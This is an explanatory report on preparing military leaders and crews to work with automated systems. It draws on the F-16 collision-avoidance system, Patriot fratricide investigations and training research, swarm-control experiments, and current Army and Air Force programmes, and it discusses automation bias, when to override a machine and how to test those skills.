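Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It has saved several pilots. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his jet out of a steep dive.

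The decision rule explains why pilots accept this. *p* is the chance that the pilot is wrong. The designers made the system wait until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, so *p* is close to 1 when it acts. *B* is the pilot's life and the jet. *H* is a few seconds of unwanted climb, which matters in a dogfight but is rarely fatal. The designers also ranked preventing a crash third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, and the pilot can still override the system.

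The student was unconscious and could not have responded to a warning light, so the system had to act on its own. This success does not justify giving a targeting system the same authority. The collision-avoidance system could rely on a map of the ground, which does not move and is not disguised. A targeting system has no such map for deciding whether a van is hostile, and if it overrules a soldier who is holding fire, it may kill a family.

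## Preparing leaders and their teams

A time window for the turret or a stop distance for the trucks works only if the lieutenant knows how the machines behave on the ground she is about to cross. Her soldiers also have to know when to press the stop button and when not to. They have little chance to learn this during the mission, because their first mistake may send a truck onto a mine.

### Six skills and how to test them

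Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no "I" in HAT*, list what people need to work with software agents and robots in human-agent teams (HATs). Everyone has to understand what the machine can do and who has which role. When the machine takes on more tasks or riskier ones, people also need to adapt, calibrate their trust and see the situation from the machine's side. This is a framework based largely on research about human teams, not an experimental result.

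A lieutenant mainly needs six skills. The tests in the table are suggestions, since no army seems to have published a test that covers all six.

| What the leader must do | How to teach it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the machine will do | Pause recordings of real runs, have her guess the next action, then show it | New recordings, scored against the most common answer |
| Name the conditions in which it fails | Show failures together with their causes | Describe the weather, ground and jamming, and ask which outputs she would doubt |
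| Give it a task | Have her write orders and run them in a simulator | An instructor carries out her order literally, and she loses points for each limit she left out |
| Wait | Show her the result of her timing beside the best timing | New situations, including some in which waiting is wrong |
| Stop it | Practise with the real controls in every mode | Unannounced emergencies mixed with harmless surprises |
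| Continue without it | Take the machine away in the middle of an exercise | The platoon finishes by hand to a set standard, or she calls off the task in time |

Predicting what a vehicle will do depends partly on settings and rules that people forget. In OPS-USERS, according to Cummings and colleagues, the operator chose before each mission whether a vehicle with time to spare should circle or search, and a vehicle could go home to refuel early if that let it complete more tasks on time. An operator who had forgotten either fact might mistake a healthy drone for a faulty one. The test also needs a baseline. If a truck stops 20 times, 12 of them routine waits for a drone and eight because it has frozen, a soldier who always answers "waiting" scores 60% without understanding anything. The examiner should also count how many of the eight freezes the soldier recognises.

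A leader can name failure conditions only if somebody has told her about them. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a paper by Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the airliner software that pushed the nose down based on data from a single sensor, and deliberately left the software out of the flight manuals. When the sensor sent false data, the pilots had to counteract a system they had never heard of, and 346 people died in two crashes.

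Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, conclude from earlier research that operators should learn how reliable a system is, why it fails, and in which situations. One study they cite found that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them what goes wrong and why. Below about 75% reliability, however, the automation was worse than none, so a sergeant who knew every weakness of a mine detector that unreliable could still do better without it.

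If a stopping test contains only emergencies, a soldier who stops the truck every time will pass. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, show how this habit could do harm with the example of a person in a self-driving car who sees a truck weaving in the next lane, assumes the car has not detected it, and takes over. If the car was allowing for an obstacle that the person had missed, the override increases the danger. The test should include cases like this and count unneeded stops as mistakes. The lieutenant should also have to explain what each order would do in the turret's current mode. Asking the director at Karbala that question in a classroom might have revealed the misunderstanding before anyone died.

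The platoon has to keep its old skills to continue without the machine. In a 2025 thesis summarised by Air University, Michael Brode argues that operators should train both with and without automation, so that they know when to override it and can carry on if it fails. Hawley and colleagues left open whether people have to learn a job by hand before they can supervise a machine that does it.

### Patriot crews and their drills

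The Army board that investigated the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 criticised the "rote drills" in the crews' training, and wrote that the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and colleagues explain that drills suit jobs whose steps have a fixed order, such as setting up a launcher, but in an air battle different sequences of actions can lead to equally good results. A trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still not know how to fight the battle.

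An inadequately trained crew can perform the drill for an incoming missile perfectly but has little basis for doubting that the track is a missile, so it will nearly always accept the computer's classification. In Hawley's view, an automated system with such a crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the manual says the crew supervises it.

Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took to qualify for similar jobs in the mid-2000s:

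| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months, including a 19-week course that was more than half maintenance |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months, including service in a unit |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

According to research on expertise, becoming an entry-level expert takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. An officer who practised 40 hours a week for eight months would complete about 1,400 hours.

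The comparison does not show that longer training prevents mistakes, because it includes no error rates. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length of training. The 5,000-hour rule also looks weaker now than it did in 2006. A 2014 review led by the psychologist Brooke Macnamara found that the amount of practice explained about a quarter of the differences in performance in games but less than 1% in professions. It is safer to let trainees qualify when they reach a standard than after a fixed number of weeks, as Hawley and colleagues also recommend.

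They cared about the kind of practice as well as the amount. In *deliberate practice*, an expert watches closely, corrects mistakes as they happen, and sets problems that train particular skills. Much of the unit training they observed was closer to free play, in which a crew ran through a scenario with little supervision. They also warned that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to play it instead of learning from it.

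Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to expect the system to be wrong some of the time, and to train with unannounced failures drawn from a whole class of possible ones. They thought adding the two shootdowns of 2003 to the training programme was not enough, because a crew that has rehearsed the false missile track at Karbala five times has learned to recognise that track, and the next false track may look different.

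### What the Army adopted

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent five years trying to get its recommendations adopted. The table combines his accounts in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) and in his 2017 paper.

| Aim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Return control of engagements to the crew | The Army added Weapon Safe, a setting in which operators must consent to each engagement |
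| Teach crews that the system can be wrong | Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and shows crews how to check a track's classification |
| Give units better equipment for training | Units can obtain stand-alone trainers |
| Rebuild training around deliberate practice | Little had happened by 2011 |
| Train for longer and keep people in the job | No substantial increase in training by 2017, and operators still moved on too soon |

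The Army bought equipment and added lessons, but changed much less about how it taught and managed careers. Hawley considered deliberate practice the most important training reform. Frequent moves reduce the benefit of any training. If soldiers need 18 months to become good supervisors and leave after 24, only a quarter are good at the job at any given time. Hawley and colleagues suggested copying Army aviation, where warrant officers remain expert pilots for their whole careers while other officers move on to staff jobs and command.

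Hawley's evidence for deliberate practice in Patriot units is thin. His team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course with expert soldiers as instructors and tried it on members of a working unit. He reports that the course worked well and was well received, but he gives no figures and was judging his own proposal. There is stronger evidence that the existing training fell short. After a field test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing wrote that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

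By then he also doubted that training could solve the whole problem. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens. This is a serious concession, since he had argued for better training for over a decade. It suggests that an army should not field a weapon whose safety depends on a well-trained operator noticing a rare mistake within seconds.

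CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same tools very differently, depending on their training, processes and policies. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the Navy spent more than ten years on research and, according to Hawley and colleagues, concluded that Aegis crews needed to practise making flexible decisions as a team. The Gettysburg's crew still fired on friendly jets in 2024, so a service can learn a lesson about training and fail to apply it on a particular ship.

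### Learning when to wait

Some skills, such as knowing when to redirect a robot swarm, are easier to measure than the ability to fight an air battle. Nagavalli and colleagues built a task in which the operator has to redirect a swarm to a new shape while it is moving towards another. They could compare each person's timing with the calculated best moment. People learned to approximate that moment, and did better when displays showed the quantities the robots were converging on, such as a common heading.

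Feedback on the group's position could help trainees time their orders, as the constructed case of the robots moving along a line shows. The best moment to redirect the group was after about 40 seconds. A trainee who gives the order six seconds early needs about 2.4 minutes in total, and one who gives it six seconds late needs about 2.1. Neither can tell from his total whether he was early or late. If the instructor also shows him where the group was when he gave the order, at 4.4 or 5.4 metres, he can see whether to wait longer next time.

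The leader could still wrongly learn that 40 seconds is a good time to wait. Training needs swarms with different speeds and goals, including goals behind the group, for which the leader should give the order at once. It also needs some runs without the special display if the leader may have to work without it in the field. A laboratory result about shapes does not show that soldiers would keep the skill under fire.

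### Explanations or examples

A leader can learn about a machine by reading its explanations or by watching what it does hundreds of times. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, argues that the military should rely on the second method. He writes that experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people defer to an AI without making the team more accurate. He thinks people should instead build intuition about machines by working with them often in realistic conditions, as they do with longtime colleagues.

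He gives two reasons why explanations fail. First, people usually believe a teammate who shows no sign of lying, and a machine never shows the signs they look for. Second, an explanation describes how the machine reached its answer, not how to find the right one. People who can find the right answer do not need the explanation, and those who cannot may just be impressed by how much work the machine did.

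Ryseff's summary of the experiments probably holds for people who have no information of their own, but it is too sweeping because it leaves out people who know part of the answer. The lieutenant cannot tell from the video whether the lane is clear. But if the truck reports that it relied on a drone's check of the ground at 0300, and she knows that enemy artillery scattered mines there at 0330, she can reject its conclusion. Reasons helped the students in Mercado's experiment, who were in a similar position.

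The evidence for intuition is less direct. Nagavalli and colleagues' result supports it for timing. Hawley also thinks that crews should build trust gradually through experience, separately for each kind of situation. An army would need an experiment that compares soldiers who learned from examples with soldiers who learned from explanations, and neither source provides one.

Ordinary experience is a poor way to learn about rare failures. If the truck's software makes a certain mistake in one run out of 50, a sergeant who watches 50 runs has a 64% chance of seeing it. He would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. An instructor can save time by showing him recordings of failures, which is close to what Hawley means by training on "tough cases". But if half the recordings show failures, the sergeant may come to expect a failure every second run and start overriding a truck that is right 98%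 of the time. The instructor also has to teach him the real rate and test him on a realistic mixture of runs.

It makes sense to teach soldiers the truck's normal behaviour through many examples, and to explain the failures that are too rare or dangerous to experience. A software update can make the examples and explanations out of date, and Dubrow and Orvis point out that users may not know what changed. The platoon could repeat a fixed set of test runs after each update so that soldiers find out which of their expectations no longer hold.

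### Choosing people

Armies could also try to select people who work well with machines. In the MIT experiment with 31 participants, Cummings and colleagues found that people with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner, which led to better performance. They write that this finding and the link between negative attitudes to drones and poor performance have implications for selection as well as training.

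These findings are far too weak to support a selection rule. Only nine people worked consistently with the planner, so if two of them had answered a question about games differently, a majority of six could have become a minority of four. The attitudes are also hard to interpret. A soldier may dislike drones because he has watched them fail, and that experience could be useful to the team. Clare later found that frequent gamers tended to trust the planner too much, so gaming might help a sergeant use good software but make him worse at noticing bad software.

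Dubrow and Orvis suggest selecting people for personality traits such as openness to new experience, tolerance for ambiguity and readiness to trust. They also recommend agreeableness, partly because agreeable people may accept an AI's decisions without fully understanding them. In an armed unit, that is a reason not to select for agreeableness, since automation bias begins with accepting decisions without understanding them. Their paper is conceptual and does not test the traits.

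An army would do better to test candidates on the work itself. The sergeant could lead a simulated breach in which the machines make some good decisions he should leave alone and some bad ones he should catch. His score is a better measure of his fitness for the job than his hobbies are.

### Swapping roles

Members of human teams often learn each other's jobs so that they can anticipate what the others need. Dubrow and Orvis want people and machines to train together too, and cite a 2013 experiment by Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah of MIT in which 36 people worked with a robot on a simple assembly job. One partner placed screws and the other drilled them in. Some people swapped roles with the robot during training, so that it learned their preferences by watching them do its job. Others taught it by rewarding good actions. Afterwards, the pairs that had swapped roles coordinated better,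 and the people in them trusted the robot more.

The robot was designed to learn in this way, and the job was short and repetitive. A driverless truck with fixed software would learn nothing from swapping roles, but the sergeant still could. In a rehearsal, he might play the truck while another soldier gives him orders, using only what the truck has: a map, a camera picture and a list of places to avoid. He will soon notice that he cannot see a soldier waving behind him and cannot match "go round the wet bit" to anything on his map.

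Dubrow and Orvis call this kind of exercise perspective taking and borrow it from the training of teams whose members come from different cultures. They reason that people expect a machine to behave like a person and misjudge it when it does not. Anania, a research psychologist at a US Navy training centre, discusses synthetic crew members for units with too few real machines to practise with, as well as job aids that help people assign tasks.

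### Training the soldiers together

Soldiers who work beside the trucks need to practise with them, even if they have a good leader. Hawley and colleagues recommend training individuals first, then crews, then larger units, because each level depends on the one below. For crews, they point to Crew Resource Management, training that airlines developed to help crews use everyone's knowledge and catch each other's mistakes. American air traffic controllers also use its principles.

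Preparation in the lieutenant's platoon begins with shared procedures. When the lead truck stops, everyone should know who reads the screen, who watches the ground and who may restart the truck. Otherwise two soldiers may respond to the same problem in opposite ways, as the controller and the collision-avoidance system did at Überlingen.

The platoon also needs an agreed way to challenge a machine. A soldier should speak up when the machine's output contradicts what he can see, when the machine is working in conditions where it is known to fail, or when its output changes for no apparent reason. He should say what he sees, what the screen shows and what he wants done: "Disturbed earth at the far end. Screen shows clear. Hold the trucks." The lieutenant then has to answer with a decision and a reason. Soldiers should also practise challenges that turn out to be mistaken.

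Hawley and colleagues found a model in organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines. These organisations treat near misses as warnings. One manager told the researchers that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day. The organisations also let whoever knows most make decisions, regardless of rank. An infantry platoon cannot vote on its orders under fire, but a private who has spent a month with the turret may understand it better than anyone senior to him.

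Crews should practice losing their communication links without warning. The instructor jams the drone's signal for one minute in one exercise and ten minutes in another. He records how long the crew takes to notice, how far the drone is from where they think it is, and what they do with orders that were waiting to go out. He should sometimes leave an outdated order in the queue and restore the link to see whether anyone cancels it. In other exercises, he can cut the voice radio but leave the machines connected, so that the sergeant still has a working truck but cannot talk to the lieutenant.

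After the exercise, the team reviews what happened. Hawley and colleagues stress that a review has to explain why a decision was right or wrong, since a replay of events teaches little. If the exercise took place in a simulator, instructors can also rerun it to find out which interventions were needed. Suppose the sergeant intervened 12 times, and the reruns show that five interventions helped, four made no difference and three made things worse. He may be surprised by which seven were unneeded, and he will learn more from them than from being told to interfere less. The instructors should do each rerun several times, because chance can make one run better than another.

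The review should also judge decisions separately from their results. For example, the sapper who reported disturbed earth may have been right to do so even if there was no mine.

### Current programmes and their results

Rowland and Hester want brigades to train with many machines at their home bases and think the Army should start before the technology is perfect, according to Military Times. Brigades would then discover failures before taking their machines to one of the large combat training centres. Ryseff likewise wants prototypes used in ordinary exercises, with precautions such as a minimum distance between vehicles and soldiers on foot. A drawback of early training is that soldiers may learn habits that are wrong for the next software version. It still seems worthwhile, because a failure found at home can lead to a redesign before it kills people in combat.

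Some units have started preparing their people to work with machines. *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem* (Dibernardo and Rowland, 2026) describes one brigade's experiment with autonomous ground vehicles in a training area. Pilots and other specialists in the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, work out how to use drone wingmen before the aircraft enter service in large numbers. The unit does not seem to have published figures on how quickly pilots learn to direct the drones or how often they intervene unnecessarily.

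At the Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas, officers use AI in planning exercises. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), by two of the college's instructors, describes students who built tools for tasks such as analysing threats, planning medical support and mapping an enemy's weak points. The instructors teach the planning process before they let students speed it up with AI, so that students can recognise a bad answer. To show why planners have to check AI output for invented content, the article gives an example in which two AI programs redrew a person's sketch of a diagram. The article claims faster work and better-informed decisions but reports no measurements.

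| Programme | Published results |
|---|---|
| Army Research Laboratory simulation with 13 soldiers | Soldiers' ratings of their workload and observations of how they coordinated |
| Deliberate-practice course for a Patriot unit | Described as positive, without figures |
| Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer | Its developers report validating it |
| Home-station training with many machines | A proposal, not yet a measured programme |
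| Air Force unit for drone wingmen | Apparently none on training |
| Staff-college exercises | Instructors' descriptions |

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop module that lets less experienced crew members practise difficult firing decisions. The module addresses the gap Hawley found between drills and judgment, and it is cheap enough to use often. But better scores on it would not by themselves show that a crew would question a false track during a real night shift.

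Of the programmes in the table, only the Army Research Laboratory simulation observed a whole mixed team against a live opponent. But Military Times mentions no second group that trained differently, so the study cannot show which kind of preparation works best.

The staff college could run such a comparison cheaply. Instructors could give two groups of students an AI-made plan with ten hidden errors. Some would be obvious and others subtle, such as an infrared-guided weapon assigned in unsuitable weather. One group would have spent the previous week learning how the software works, and the other looking at examples of its mistakes. The instructors would count the errors each group caught and the correct parts of the plan each group made worse.
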